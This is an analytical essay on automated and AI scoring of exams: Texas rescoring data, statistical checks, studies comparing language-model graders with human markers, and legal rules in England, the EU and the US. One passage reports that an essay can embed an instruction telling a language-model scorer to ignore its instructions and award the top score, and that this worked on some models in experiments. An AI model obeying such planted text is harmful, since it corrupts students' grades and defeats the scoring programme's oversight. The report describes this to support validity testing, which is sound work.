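If agreement is normally 70%, the standard error for a sample this large is also about 0.2 points, so a supervisor who looked only at the overall rate would have no reason to suspect a fault. Doubling the sample would reduce the standard error to 0.12 points, but the fall in agreement would still be too small to stand out clearly.

Counting the very large disagreements would be much better. If the engine and a person normally differ by four points or more on one essay in 10,000, a sample of 75,000 should contain seven or eight such cases. If a third of the 140 wrong scores were off by that much, as one of the three in Lowell was, there would be about 47 more, which anyone watching the count would notice.

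Checking agreement separately for each batch could also help, because a temporary fault is likely to affect essays scored at about the same time. If all 1,400 wrongly scored essays were in a single batch of 10,000, the sample from that batch would contain 1,000 essays, including 140 of the wrongly scored ones, and agreement would drop by about ten points.

Even if the sample exposed the fault, someone would still have to find the other 1,260 wrong scores by working out what they had in common. The sample may also miss a fault that affects very few essays. The chance that a 10% sample includes at least one of n affected essays is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 65% for ten essays and 41% for five.

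### What rescoring requests can show

The Lowell teacher could spot the problem because teachers know what their pupils can usually do. Texas schools have begun to use this kind of knowledge on a large scale:

| Spring reading tests | Rescoring requests | Scores raised |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2,758 | Not given |
| 2025 | About 21,600 | About 6,200 (28%), with reviews still under way |
| 2026 | 64,489 | More than 13,300 (21%) |

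The 2026 figures come from Menchaca, and the 2025 ones mostly from The Dallas Morning News' *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025). The 2024 figure may not be comparable, since one district, Dallas, said it had asked for reviews of more than 4,600 answers that year. The increase doesn't show that the engine got worse. Allison Matney of the Texas Center for School Accountability attributed it to districts learning that they could ask for reviews.

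Of the scores raised after a rescore in 2026, people had given 42% and the engine 58%. If people first scored a little over a quarter of all answers, as in 2024, their scores were about twice as likely to be raised as the engine's. This could be because people get the harder answers. Schools may also have asked for rescores of people's scores and the engine's at different rates. But the engine isn't the only source of disputed scores.

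The share of scores that went up isn't an error rate, because schools choose answers that look scored too low and Texas doesn't lower a score after a rescore. If two careful readers gave different totals to 40% of essays, and the second reader's total was higher in half of those cases, 20% of scores would go up even if the original scoring had no particular fault. That is close to the actual rate in 2026. In July 2025, a Texas appeals court ruled against districts that had challenged the tests. Chief Justice Scott Brister wrote that a rescore can show whether the engine and a person agreed, but not necessarily which was right.

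Ordinary disagreement is a much less convincing explanation for the 2025 grade 3 results. Statewide, about 70% of the grade 3 tests that schools submitted came back with higher scores. In Dallas, 85% of roughly 450 did, and scores rose by at least four points out of ten in nearly 40% of cases. Jumps of that size could come from people overturning some automatic zeros or from a fault in the engine. Rescoring requests can therefore expose a serious problem in one grade even when they are little help in estimating the overall error rate.

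San Angelo LIVE!'s *STAAR Rescoring Requests Spike After Schools Question Computer Grading* (2026) reports the state's figure that rescoring changed the scores of less than 0.5% of all written answers on the reading tests. But schools made only about one request for every 50 tests, so nobody knows how many of the other scores a person would have raised.

The results can matter a great deal to students. At one Dallas high school, 22 of the 59 tests submitted came back with higher scores, and seven students went from failing to passing. Some no longer had to take remedial English, and one could stay in a class period with the basketball team.

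Who benefits from rescoring depends partly on who can afford to risk the fee. The Texas Education Agency's *Reporting Events* says that a district must pay $50 for each rescored test if the score doesn't improve. Scores didn't improve on 65% of Dallas's 5,420 rescored tests, so the fees would come to about $176,000. The school's principal doubted that parents there, most of whom have low incomes, would risk $50. If a district doesn't request rescoring, its students may never find out that a score was too low.

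### What Texas has changed since

Since December 2025, the Texas Education Agency has rescored essays without a request if the student's total on the reading and writing test is within one point of the next performance level. A state law, House Bill 8, requires people to rescore certain tests automatically from 2027–28, but the agency started early with the high school tests. The agency's *STAAR Grades 3–8 2026 Test Administration Reporting Student Data File Format* includes a new field for automatic essay rescores, so the practice seems to have spread to the lower grades.

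Automatically rescoring students who land close to a performance level is a sensible use of people's time, since a single point can change these students' results. It also helps families who would never have risked paying for a rescore. But it can miss the biggest errors. If a student should be two points above a performance level but wrongly loses six points on an essay, the student ends up four points below it, outside the range for an automatic rescore.

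The agency also told The Austin Chronicle's *Making the Grade* that it pauses scoring if the engine doesn't reproduce human scores well enough, then has the engine reprogrammed and rescores all the affected answers. David DeMatthews, a professor of education policy at the University of Texas, worried that this kind of monitoring would weaken over the years as "people stop checking."

Cost is a strong reason not to go back to having people score every answer. The agency says going back would take four to five times as many human scorers, cost $15 million to $20 million more a year and delay the results.

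### Which check finds which errors

No single way of choosing answers finds every kind of mistake:

| How answers reach a person | Errors it is good at finding | Errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| At random | A general decline, or a bias against a large group | Rare faults, unless someone looks at the largest disagreements |
| Low confidence | Close calls between two scores | Scores that are wrong but have high confidence |
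| Near a performance level | Small errors that change a result | Large errors that move a student far from the level |
| Rescoring requests | Scores that look much too low to someone who knows the student | Lenient scores, and low scores that nobody questions |

Confidence-based checking could easily have missed the fault in Massachusetts. If part of an essay is lost before it reaches the engine, for example, the engine may score the remaining text with high confidence. A random sample is the best basis for comparing groups of students. In Texas, a random sample showed that the engine did not meet the state's standard on one English II question for boys and for students still learning English.

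Checking the scoring rules can correct many scores at once. Every year, Texas experts review answers of a number, word or short phrase, which the essay-scoring engine doesn't handle. Menchaca (2026), in *11 Texas districts, campuses to see A-F ratings increase*, reports that about 27,200 students received more credit through the 2026 review, without their schools having to ask. If experts decide that a phrase deserves credit, the state can give that credit to everyone who wrote it. Essays are much harder to correct this way because no two are quite alike.

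### Confidence and language models

Low confidence can also show where the rubric is unclear. *LLM-based Automated Grading with Human-in-the-Loop* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a language model grades short answers and generates questions about the rubric. Experts reply to the questions linked to the lowest-confidence grades. The system tests whether each reply leads to correct grades on answers that people have already marked, then uses the helpful replies to add explanations to the rubric.

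The system graded more accurately than earlier methods on six questions about the knowledge needed to teach mathematics. However, a language model answered some of the questions meant for experts, so the results are only partly evidence of what human advice can add. Asking experts is still attractive because one clarification can improve many scores.

Another possibility is to ask people about only part of an answer. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, work out which parts of a judgement are most worth sending to a person. In the simplest version of their formula, the value of asking about one part is

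value = (relevance to the final result)² × (human variation that the AI doesn't track)

Whether people should score an answer depends on the kind of error the software makes, not the size of the gap between human and AI scores. If software always marks grammar one point too low but ranks the essays correctly, the programme can add a point to every grammar score without having people score the essays. If the software gives nearly every essay a 2 while people's scores range from 0 to 3, it misses real differences, and human scoring can help a lot.

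Tan and colleagues tested this on 3,408 papers submitted to a computer science conference, dividing each review into ten aspects. They predicted the reviewers' average score almost as well with human judgements on three well-chosen aspects as with all ten. Having people judge the aspects on which they differed most from the AI worked substantially worse. But another language model had extracted the human judgements from existing reviews, so the method might work less well in practice. Nobody has shown that it works for exams.

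It is also unclear which part of an essay a programme should send to people. On the randomly chosen essays in Texas, the engine's kappa was 0.81 to 0.88 for conventions and 0.86 to 0.92 for ideas, which is a reason to send conventions. But ideas are worth six of the ten points, and human scores for them vary more. A rough calculation suggests that the engine leaves slightly more of the variation in human scores unexplained for ideas than for conventions. Some of that variation is disagreement between human scorers, which one more reader won't necessarily resolve.

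## Are human scores the right standard?

When a scoring engine and a person give an answer different scores, the engine's may be right. Yet testing programmes judge their engines by how well they match human scores. In Texas, a person's score also replaces the engine's, even on randomly chosen answers. On those answers, the engine matched a person slightly more often than a second person did.

### How human error limits agreement

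Imagine that hundreds of qualified people score the same essay independently. Measurement specialists call the average of all their scores the essay's *true score*. One person's score is the true score plus an error, perhaps because that person is tired, unusually strict or missed a point. If the errors are unrelated to the true scores, then

reliability = variance of true scores / (variance of true scores + variance of errors)

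Suppose that the reliability is 0.70. Two people's scores would then correlate at about 0.70. An engine that gave every essay its exact true score would correlate with one person's scores at only

√0.70 = 0.84

and the person's errors would account for the whole shortfall. An engine that reached 0.75 would already be closer to the true scores than a person is. Its estimated correlation with them would be 0.75 / 0.84, or about 0.90, compared with 0.84 for one person. If a programme demanded a correlation of 0.90 with a single scorer, only an engine that had picked up that scorer's personal habits could pass.

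Adding scorers raises the limit. The average of four independent scores would have a reliability of (4 × 0.70) / (1 + 3 × 0.70) = 0.90, and a perfect engine would correlate with it at 0.95. But a true score in this sense is only the average score people would give. If nearly all of them undervalue essays in an unfamiliar dialect, their average will be too low, and an engine that scored those essays fairly would look less accurate.

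In *Validity Arguments for Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2024), Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues at ETS, the organisation behind the TOEFL English test, compared GPT-4 with human scorers and with e-rater, ETS's older scoring engine. On 123 TOEFL answers, two people's scores correlated at 0.70, while the average of the two AI scores correlated with the second person's at 0.84.

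This may have been partly luck. GPT-4's scores alone correlated with the second person's at 0.79, but in a larger set of TOEFL scores they correlated with human scores at only 0.61. On Praxis, a test for future teachers, two people's scores correlated at 0.94, while the average of the AI scores correlated with human scores at only 0.75.

### Replacing a score or combining two

Suppose the engine's errors have a variance of 1 and a person's have a variance of 4. Suppose also that the errors are independent and that neither scorer is too harsh or too lenient overall.

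| Final score | Error variance |
|---|---|
| Engine alone | 1 |
| Person alone | 4 |
| Simple average | 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 4 = 1.25 |
| 80% engine, 20% person | 0.64 × 1 + 0.04 × 4 = 0.80 |

Replacing the engine's score with the person's would quadruple the error variance of the checked scores. A simple average of the two scores would also be slightly worse than the engine's score alone. The 80:20 mix is best because it weights each score in inverse proportion to its error variance.

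The benefit of combining the two scores disappears if the person and the engine tend to make the same mistakes, which is quite likely when the engine has learned from human scores. With a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, the best mix gives the person's score no weight.

A person's score helps much more where the engine is biased. If the engine scores a certain style of essay three points too low, its average squared error on those essays is 3² + 1 = 10, compared with 4 for a person, so replacing its score with a person's would be clearly better. To choose sensibly between replacing the engine's score and combining it with a person's, programmes need to know how large both kinds of error are, which requires several people to score the same answers.

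### Two exams with two graders each

Computer science exams provide the best evidence that AI can be more reliable than a person. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues, 2026) studied a computer vision exam at a Saudi university, in which two people independently marked each of 570 students' code. Their totals differed by an average of 2.61 marks out of 35. The average difference ranged from 0.85 to 3.55 marks across the ten pairs of graders, so the choice of grader affected some students' marks much more than others'.

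The researchers tried 171 combinations of model and instructions. The best combination, which used Google's Gemini 3 Flash, differed from the two graders' average by 1.64 marks. This comparison favours the AI, because averaging two people's marks removes some of their errors. If all graders were equally good and their errors were independent, a third grader would differ from the average by about 2.3 marks and a perfect marker by about 1.3. By the same rough calculation, Gemini's error variance was a little under a third of a grader's, not far from the invented ratio of 1 to 4.

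Habibullah and colleagues also compared the models with each grader separately, which is fairer. On average, Gemini's scores were 0.54 marks closer to a grader's than the two graders' scores were to each other. GPT-5.5 did about as well as a human grader, and Claude Opus 5 did worse. On a machine learning exam with 1,038 students, scores from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were all closer to the graders' average than the graders' scores were to each other.

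The researchers rightly say that these results show greater reliability, not greater correctness. The AI never ran the students' code, and nobody measured how often it marked down valid but unconventional solutions.

Its success also depended on the instructions. One version told the model to be a "HARSH teaching assistant", award the minimum defensible score and never give partial credit for work that didn't run correctly. With this instruction, 14 of the 17 open models, which anyone can download, were wrong by at least 8 marks on average. Three of them gave almost everyone zero. GPT-5.5's average error rose from 2.43 to 4.43 marks and Claude Opus 5's from 3.54 to 5.17, both still below 8. On the machine learning exam, the same instruction made seven of the open models more accurate, because they had been too generous before.

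A teacher could easily write such an instruction. Human marks don't have to be very accurate to reveal the damage, since graders who differ by 2.61 marks can still show that a model is wrong by 8.

The researchers also used human marks to fix the problem, training five small open models on about 3,900 examples that people had marked. On work by students excluded from the training, all five models did at least about as well as a human grader on both exams, and the harsh instructions changed their average error by at most 0.32 marks. Training on many people's marks can average out individual errors, so an engine can become more reliable than the people it learned from.

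### Essays at three universities

AI did much worse on essays in OpRaise, a project led by the University of Cambridge. The researchers collected 761 psychology essays from 125 students, all with official marks out of 100, and had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash mark them. The project's report, OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment*, compares the models' combined marks with the official ones:

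| University | Essays | Same degree class | Average difference in marks | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 133 | 63% | 5.2 | 0.61 |
| Nottingham | 172 | 53% | 5.2 | 0.42 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 456 | 35% | 8.3 | 0.33 |

The University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* says AI matched the degree class around half the time. That figure is the average of the rates at the three universities. The rate across all essays is about 44%, because most of them came from Manchester Metropolitan.

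*Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues), published in October 2026, gives a fuller analysis. It covers the same number of essays from the same universities, with the same models, funders and several of the same researchers, so it evidently comes from the same project and isn't independent confirmation. Its test is stricter, because the researchers used 153 essays to choose their instructions for the models and reported results only for the other 608. Agreement on degree class hardly changed.

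The models' marks were closer to the middle than the human marks. When the human marks of two essays differed by 10 points, the AI marks differed by only about 3. The AI gave about 12 points less than people did to essays they had given a First (70 or more), and about 12 points more to essays they had marked below 50.

Even a perfect marker would appear to do some of this. An essay with a very high mark is more likely to have been lucky with its marker than unlucky, so its true score is probably a little lower. If human marks had a reliability of 0.70, a 10-point gap in marks would correspond to an average gap of 7 points in true scores. Reliability would have to be about 0.3 to explain a gap of 3 points this way. Corsi and colleagues cite correlations of 0.47 to 0.93 between two markers on psychology degrees, so human error probably explains only part of the effect.

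An unsure marker can also reduce the average error by giving marks near the middle. When the researchers stretched Claude's marks to match the spread of the human ones, kappa rose from 0.39 to 0.49, but the average error also rose, from 7.4 to 7.6 marks. Choosing instructions by average error, as this project did, may therefore favour cautious marks that are unfair to the best students.

### Who was wrong when the models agreed?

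All three models scored too high, or all three scored too low, on 63% of the essays. This would have happened on 19% if their errors had been unrelated. Corsi and colleagues conclude that the models share errors, so having one model check another may reinforce a mistake.

This may well be true, but errors in the human marks would produce the same pattern. If a person gives 58 to an essay that deserves 66, three accurate models will all seem to score it 8 points too high. None of the essays had a second, independent human mark, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't fully separate human error from real differences in judgement. They could learn a lot by having several people re-mark essays on which the models agreed with each other but not with the official mark, without showing them any earlier marks.

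There is better evidence that the models relied too much on the surface of the writing. Features such as length and vocabulary, together with the university, explained 32% to 37% of the variation in each model's marks but only 11% in the human marks. Random error in the human marks lowers the 11% figure, but correcting for a reliability of just 0.47 would raise it only to about 24%. The AI marks also rose with sentence complexity, while the human marks showed no such trend, but the human estimate is imprecise, so this difference could be due to chance.

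Human error might also help explain why the results varied between universities. Corsi and colleagues found that the mix of grades explained only about an eighth of the gap in average error between Cambridge and Manchester Metropolitan, although the University of Cambridge had initially suspected that the range of grades was responsible. The rest of the gap could come from the assignments, the students' writing or the human marks. If people marked less consistently at one university, any AI would look less accurate there.

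### The kind of work matters

Gemini 3 Flash was the best grader on the computer vision exam but was among the models that struggled with psychology essays. Although the studies used different instructions, the kind of work being graded probably explains much of the difference in performance.

In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) found a similar contrast within one subject. They tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2. The models ranked answers to structured questions in much the same order as people did, with correlations above 0.6, but on 55 sets of physics essays the correlation was near zero. Giving the models example essays with marks brought their average mark close to the human average but didn't improve the ranking.

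Matching the average score is weak evidence that a marker is accurate. If five essays deserve 12, 14, 16, 18 and 20, a marker who gives them 20, 18, 16, 14 and 12 has the right average and spread but ranks the essays in reverse order.

The human marks in this study weren't perfect either. On 1,151 structured questions, most worth only one or two marks, three people gave the same mark 77% of the time. A mistake in the official solution would probably do more harm than one marker's slip, because the models became less accurate when the researchers deliberately gave them false solutions. The marked answers came from older AI models instead of students, so students' work might give different results.

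Even the direction of AI's errors varies, so a university can't safely apply a correction worked out at another. The models in the Cambridge-led project marked slightly too low on average, but Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* (2026) reports a study that found the opposite.

All these models have successors. The newest models in these studies, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5, marked only the computer science exams, so current models may mark essays better than these results suggest.

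### When the human marks change

*Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (AlGhamdi, 2026) reports much closer agreement on a handwritten computer graphics exam, which included drawings and answers in Arabic and English. AlGhamdi, who taught the course, marked 20 papers before seeing any marks from Claude Opus 4.6. The two sets of totals correlated at 0.97 and differed by an average of 0.85 marks out of 20, and the AI usually gave the higher total.

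AlGhamdi calculated these figures after comparing the two sets and revising 11 human and 7 AI grades on individual questions. Eight of the human grades were raised to match the AI's. The AI's mistakes included rewarding keywords without understanding and misreading a crossed-out answer. The revisions may all be right, but AlGhamdi made them knowing the AI's grades, and they make the agreement look better than it originally was. AlGhamdi also reviewed only disagreements, so any mistake that the human and the AI both made would remain.

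Even so, the comparison shows that AI can help find human mistakes. In *The black box of AI assessment*, Christodoulou and Wheadon (2026) report something similar from No More Marking, a company they help run, whose judges choose the better of two pieces of writing. They say most of the big disagreements between people and AI come from people pressing the wrong button or being misled by bad handwriting. They also suggest that in some ways the AI is better than people at rewarding what people want.

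Their overall figures don't show this. Two people agree about 85% of the time, and a person and the AI agree 82% to 83% of the time. If one piece in each pair is truly better, all pairs are equally difficult and everyone's mistakes are independent, then a person would be right about 92% of the time and the AI about 89%, making the AI nearly as good as a person but not better. A second human judgement on the largest disagreements would still be a good use of time.

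### What agreement can't establish

An engine can match people's scores for the wrong reasons, for instance by rewarding long essays if the best students happen to write the most. Casabianca and colleagues therefore argue that a programme needs several kinds of evidence, and more of it for generative AI than for older engines, because nobody can trace exactly how a large model reaches a score. They applied their standards to their own trial of GPT-4:

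| What a programme should show | Evidence from the GPT-4 trial |
|---|---|
| Scores agree with carefully produced human scores | Kappa of 0.55 to 0.76, depending on the test |
| Experts find that the reasons for the scores fit the rubric | Reasons accurate for 65% of the answers reviewed |
| The same answer gets the same score at different times | Not tested |
| Scores relate to other test results as human scores do | No data |
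| The engine handles off-topic answers and attempts to trick it | Not tested |
| Scores are fair to different groups | Too few answers |
| Using the scores has acceptable consequences | No data |

They concluded that the evidence was too weak to justify using GPT-4's scores alone on these tests. A better model would need the same checks. Some attempts to trick a scoring engine are specific to language models, such as an essay that tells the model to ignore its instructions and award the top score. In the researchers' experiments, this worked on some models but not others.

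The checks would take a lot of expert time, and Casabianca and colleagues warn that scoring with a ready-made model may save less money than programmes hope. Older scoring engines need most of the same evidence, and human scorers need much of it too. A programme that requires this evidence only for AI scores may overlook similar problems in its human scores.

### How little human involvement could be enough?

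Casabianca and colleagues end by imagining a system with no expert-written rubric, no comparison with human scores and no human monitoring. They ask how much human involvement a valid score needs at a minimum, especially when the stakes are high, but don't answer.

One reply is that people must stay involved because they decide what a test should measure. An engine can learn which essays people admire, but people have to decide whether originality should count for more than correct grammar, because that depends on what students ought to learn. Christodoulou and Wheadon want to keep human judgement in marking because students should learn to write "in ways that other humans appreciate". Many students also object to AI marking for other reasons, but this argument doesn't depend on their objections.

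This is a strong argument for some human judgement, but it doesn't require a person to score every answer, or one person's score to overrule the engine's. People could define the construct when they write the rubric, though they also have to agree on example answers, as they do in range-finding. Students may also change how they write once they know what an engine rewards, so people need to keep reading new answers.

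A reasonable minimum for an essay test might be to have experts write the rubric and four of them independently score the same 300 new essays each year. At three minutes per reading, the scoring would take 60 hours. The average of their scores would be a much better standard than single scores. If the engine's scores correlated with that average at about 0.9, the sample would be large enough to estimate the correlation to within about 0.02. But 300 essays are far too few to find rare faults or compare small groups, so the programme would still need a larger random sample and a way to deal with unusual answers.

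It is harder to see how an essay test could do without human scores altogether. Christodoulou and Wheadon offer some evidence that doesn't depend on direct agreement with human scores. Their AI's results for the same children are consistent over time, and they show writing improving quickly at first and then more slowly, as expected from earlier research. But a program that only counted words might also produce consistent results that rise with age, so someone still has to read the essays to find out what the AI is giving high scores for.

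Computer code is an easier case because a program can run it to test whether it works. People still have to decide what the code should do and how much credit a good but unfinished attempt deserves.

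## Who is answerable for the result?

A student who thinks a mark is wrong needs someone who can explain it and has the power to change it, even if the software marks better than most people. Laws and professional rules therefore give people duties that don't depend on whether they are more accurate than the software, but the duties themselves differ a good deal.

### England's rule that a person must mark

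Ofqual has one of the strictest rules. In September 2023 it told the roughly 240 awarding organisations it oversees, which issue about 11 million certificates a year, that using AI as the sole marker of students' work breaks its regulations. Ofqual (2024) explains that the regulations require human judgement in marking decisions, and that AI could introduce bias, errors and marks that nobody can account for. The requirement for human judgement rests on the definition of an assessor, which Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work* quotes as "a person who undertakes marking or the review of marking". Ofqual updated its policy in July 2026 but stated that "our regulatory approach remains the same", in a notice repeated in BATOD's *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*.

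Williamson takes the rule to exclude AI as the primary marker too, so Texas and New Jersey, where an engine alone scores most essays, would break it. This reading leaves little room for the supervisor view in English exams. The gatekeeper and collaborator views could both fit the rule, but the definition doesn't specify how closely a person reviewing a mark must read the answer. Williamson also asks whether experts who only monitor the statistics would count as reviewing the marks.

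Ofqual is much more open to AI checking human marking than to the reverse. In one arrangement that Williamson describes, a person and an AI mark the same answer separately, and a reviewer looks at it if their marks differ widely. This avoids anchoring but saves no marking time.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act classes some uses of AI as high-risk, which means they are legal but carry extra duties. Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* lists the high-risk uses in education: deciding admissions, evaluating what students have learned, assessing what level of education suits them, and detecting cheating in tests.

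A high-risk system is still high-risk when a teacher is in charge of it. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) state that human involvement "has no effect on the classification". Software that only proposes grades is high-risk if the grades count towards a final result, while software that gives feedback on practice work is not. The draft exempts tools that look for unclear wording in a teacher's exam, and tools that flag odd patterns in a teacher's grading as long as a person investigates them. Like Ofqual, the Commission is less concerned about using AI to check people's work than about relying on people to check AI.

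The draft is less clear about software that writes questions. The European Commission exempts a tool that generates questions to help an educator assess whether a student is ready for a course, because the tool only helps with preparation. But it exempts the exam checker partly because the checker doesn't change an exam's content or difficulty. Software that writes a whole final exam determines both, and none of the Commission's examples covers it.

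Article 14 of the Act requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias. Awareness may not be enough, since the Greek teachers rated the AI as less able than a colleague but still corrected its harsh mark by less than they corrected a colleague's. Article 26 requires the school or university using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

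These duties fit the supervisor view best, because an overseer must be able to override any score but doesn't have to approve each one. They don't apply yet, because an amendment in July 2026 moved the planned start date for educational systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The law firm Steptoe advises organisations to use the extra time to assess their systems and set up testing and monitoring.

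The EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, already applies and can require more. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. Colonna (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Education (AIED)*, sets out three conditions for this right to apply: the decision concerns an individual, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects. An engine that alone determines whether a student fails a final exam would probably meet all three, but one that scores a single short answer among fifty might not.

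The regulation allows exceptions, for example where national law permits the automated decision, but the organisation must then protect the person's rights, usually by giving them the right to have a human intervene, to put their own case and to contest the decision. A programme could therefore have a person judge every result or, if an exception applied, let the engine score the answers and provide a proper human review for anyone who asked.

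Colonna reports that courts and data protection authorities expect reviewers to be trained, to assess the output critically, and to be able to change the decision. A signature alone therefore wouldn't satisfy Article 22. She also finds that EU law divides responsibility between the companies that build these systems and the institutions that use them, but leaves the teacher's role unclear.

### Professional standards in the United States

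In the United States, professional standards and state contracts assign much of the responsibility for results. The current *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* date from 2014, before generative AI, and they call for evidence more than for any particular human role. Under Standard 6.8, programmes that score complex answers by computer should document the method's accuracy. Standard 6.11, which Lorié and Dadey quote, covers automatically generated interpretations, such as a written report on what a pupil's score means. The programme should make available the "sources, rationale, and empirical basis" for these interpretations and describe their limits. A programme could have a person approve every report and still fail this standard if it had no evidence that the reports were right.

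In their guide for the Center for Assessment, Lorié and Dadey want human "ownership" as well as oversight, so that a person is responsible for reviewing how the system works and what it produces. They would also keep experts mainly responsible for defining what a test measures. Their advice fits the gatekeeper view for writing questions and comes close to the supervisor view for scoring answers.

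Contractors run most of this software and keep many of their methods private, so Lorié and Dadey advise state agencies buying it to specify where the contractor may use AI, what evidence it must supply and who oversees the work. Their advice isn't binding, but a contract can make such terms enforceable, as New Jersey's did with its minimum agreement rates.

### Academic judgement

British universities have an unusual reason to care who decides a mark, because the law limits outside review of academic judgment. A student in England or Wales who is unhappy with a university's response to a complaint can go to the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), but the Higher Education Act 2004 bars it from ruling on "matters of academic judgment". The OIA can check whether the university followed a fair procedure and got its facts right, but it can't decide that an essay deserved 65 instead of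 58. The courts have long taken a similar view.

Jim Dickinson argues in Wonkhe's *AI marking could cost universities their get out of jail free card* (2026) that AI marking could weaken this protection. The OIA's definition of academic judgement covers matters "where the opinion of an academic expert is essential". A decision doesn't qualify just because an academic made it. Dickinson infers from this that the protection depends on an expert having looked at the work and formed a view. A student can't dispute that view, but can dispute whether anyone formed one, because who or what decided a mark is a question of fact.

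In a case summary that the OIA published in July 2025, an MBA student claimed that AI had written the feedback on a dissertation, and the university denied it. The OIA found it reasonable to trust the marker's account of how they had marked the work over an AI detection tool's result. If the university had officially used AI to suggest the mark, the marker would have had a harder time explaining how they decided on it.

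Universities usually reply that an academic will check and sign off every mark. Dickinson doubts that this helps, because people tend to accept a number they have already seen. He adds that checking saves time only when the academic skips most of the thinking, and that the judgement is then no longer their own.

The first part of this argument is convincing. If a lecturer approved an AI's mark without reading the essay, it is hard to see whose expert opinion the university would be defending. But Dickinson cites no ruling against a university on this ground. An academic who reads the essay carefully and then agrees with the AI has surely formed a view, just as second markers are still thought to exercise judgement even though they often see the first mark. A student who won such a case would be more likely to get a fresh mark from an academic than a higher mark from the OIA.

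The claim about saving time is too strong, because marking involves writing as well as reading. *The risks of letting AI mark assessments and give feedback* (Copeland, 2026) gives the example of an instructor with 50 essays of 1,500 words who writes 200 words of feedback on each. Reading the essays at 250 words a minute takes five hours, and writing the feedback at 20 words a minute takes more than eight. The instructor could read every essay, decide the mark, note the main reasons and let AI turn the notes into feedback. This would save several hours and leave the judgement with the instructor.

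Copeland worries that AI will draft feedback with little involvement from the instructor, which would deprive students of the expertise they came for. Starting from the instructor's notes should largely prevent this. It would also give the university a record of the instructor's judgement before the AI contributed, which it would need as evidence if a student complained.

### Are students owed a human reader?

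Some people object to AI marking even when the marks are accurate and someone can defend them, because they see assessment as a kind of social contract. *Artificial intelligence for educational measurement* (van Haastrecht, de Groot and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a pair of promises, in which the student promises to work honestly and the teacher promises to assess that work honestly. A teacher who hands the essay to software without reading it has arguably broken the second promise, just as a student who hands the assignment to ChatGPT has broken the first.

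Williamson applies the idea to national exams. Students in England expect an outside expert to judge their work at 16 and 18, whatever their background. She draws on research about "legitimate expectations", which can come from an explicit promise or established practice. Grading changes during the COVID-19 pandemic, which included the use of an algorithm, showed how strongly people can react when the terms change.

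This is a good argument against changing the rules for students who have already started a course. It is a weaker argument against ever changing them, because expectations based on established practice can change. If an exam board announced AI marking three years ahead, new students would start their courses knowing about it.

A better argument for a permanent right is that people write differently when they expect someone to understand them. Williamson quotes Bennett and Zhang, who ask how it affects writers to know that their audience "cannot, in any real sense, understand and react to it". Nobody seems to know how large this effect is. It should matter most in a class or seminar, where the teacher and student can reply to each other. Students never hear from the stranger who marks their national exam. Van Haastrecht and colleagues, who work for the Dutch testing organisation Cito, accept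 that the contract between student and teacher plays a relatively minor role in central exams. They think trust in the Dutch exams rests largely on teachers' help in writing the questions.

The personal argument for a human reader is weakest in national exams, where England's rule is strictest. Ofqual's rule makes more sense as a way to protect public confidence, since millions of people rely on the grades and few of them could judge a technical defence of the software.

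Surveys suggest that students dislike AI marking. Copeland cites studies in South Africa and South Korea in which students often distrusted AI as a grader, and notes that many find AI feedback impersonal. Dickinson says students tend to be "vehemently opposed" when asked whether academics should use AI to mark, but he doesn't put much weight on such answers because the questions often leave out what kind of marking it is, whether a person is involved and what else the university could do with the money. A more useful survey would offer real choices, such as one tired examiner, an AI whose marks a person checks, or a person whose marks an AI checks. It could also ask whether students would wait three more weeks for a human mark.

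### The reply that students are owed consistent marks

Students also have a claim to marks that don't depend on who reads their work. Ofqual's conditions require markers to understand the criteria and apply them accurately and consistently. The e-Assessment Association's *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update* points out that human markers get tired and that their standards drift. It argues that AI should be judged on whether it makes assessment more accurate and fairer, and that nobody should expect it to be perfect.

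The association promotes technology in assessment, so its optimism is unsurprising. It reports a project in which AI agreed with moderated benchmark marks more than 91% of the time. That figure means little without knowing how many marks each answer carried and how often two people would have agreed. The argument is still sound. A student who loses a university place because of a harsh marker has a real grievance, and the fact that the marker was human does little to lessen it.

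The reply is strong for computer code, where some models are more consistent than human graders, but weak for psychology essays, where OpRaise found that AI often gave a different degree class. Where AI marks well, a programme can often meet both claims by having a person mark the work and an AI check the marks. This costs more than using either alone, so the conflict is partly about money.

Supporters of AI also say that critics hold it to a double standard, because human markers can't fully explain their decisions either. Zerilli and colleagues make this argument about AI in general, and Williamson sets it out along with a reply by the philosopher Maclure. Maclure accepts that individuals reason badly, but says this is why institutions have procedures to catch their mistakes. In exams, these include training, agreed examples, monitoring and appeals.

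The reply works well against a lecturer who pastes essays into a chatbot, but less well against a programme that puts its engine through similar checks, as Texas does in part. A difference remains in appeals, where a marker can answer a new question about an essay. A language model can answer too, but Williamson cites evidence that its stated reasons don't necessarily match how it reached the score, so an appeals panel would be unwise to treat them as an account of what happened.

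### A name on the form

City & Guilds' *Using AI with confidence*, a guide for centres that mark their own assessments, makes assessors "fully accountable" for their marks even when they use AI. This is reasonable for an assessor who chose the tool, read the work and could have ignored its suggestion, but much less so for one whose employer requires the tool and allows a minute for each essay.

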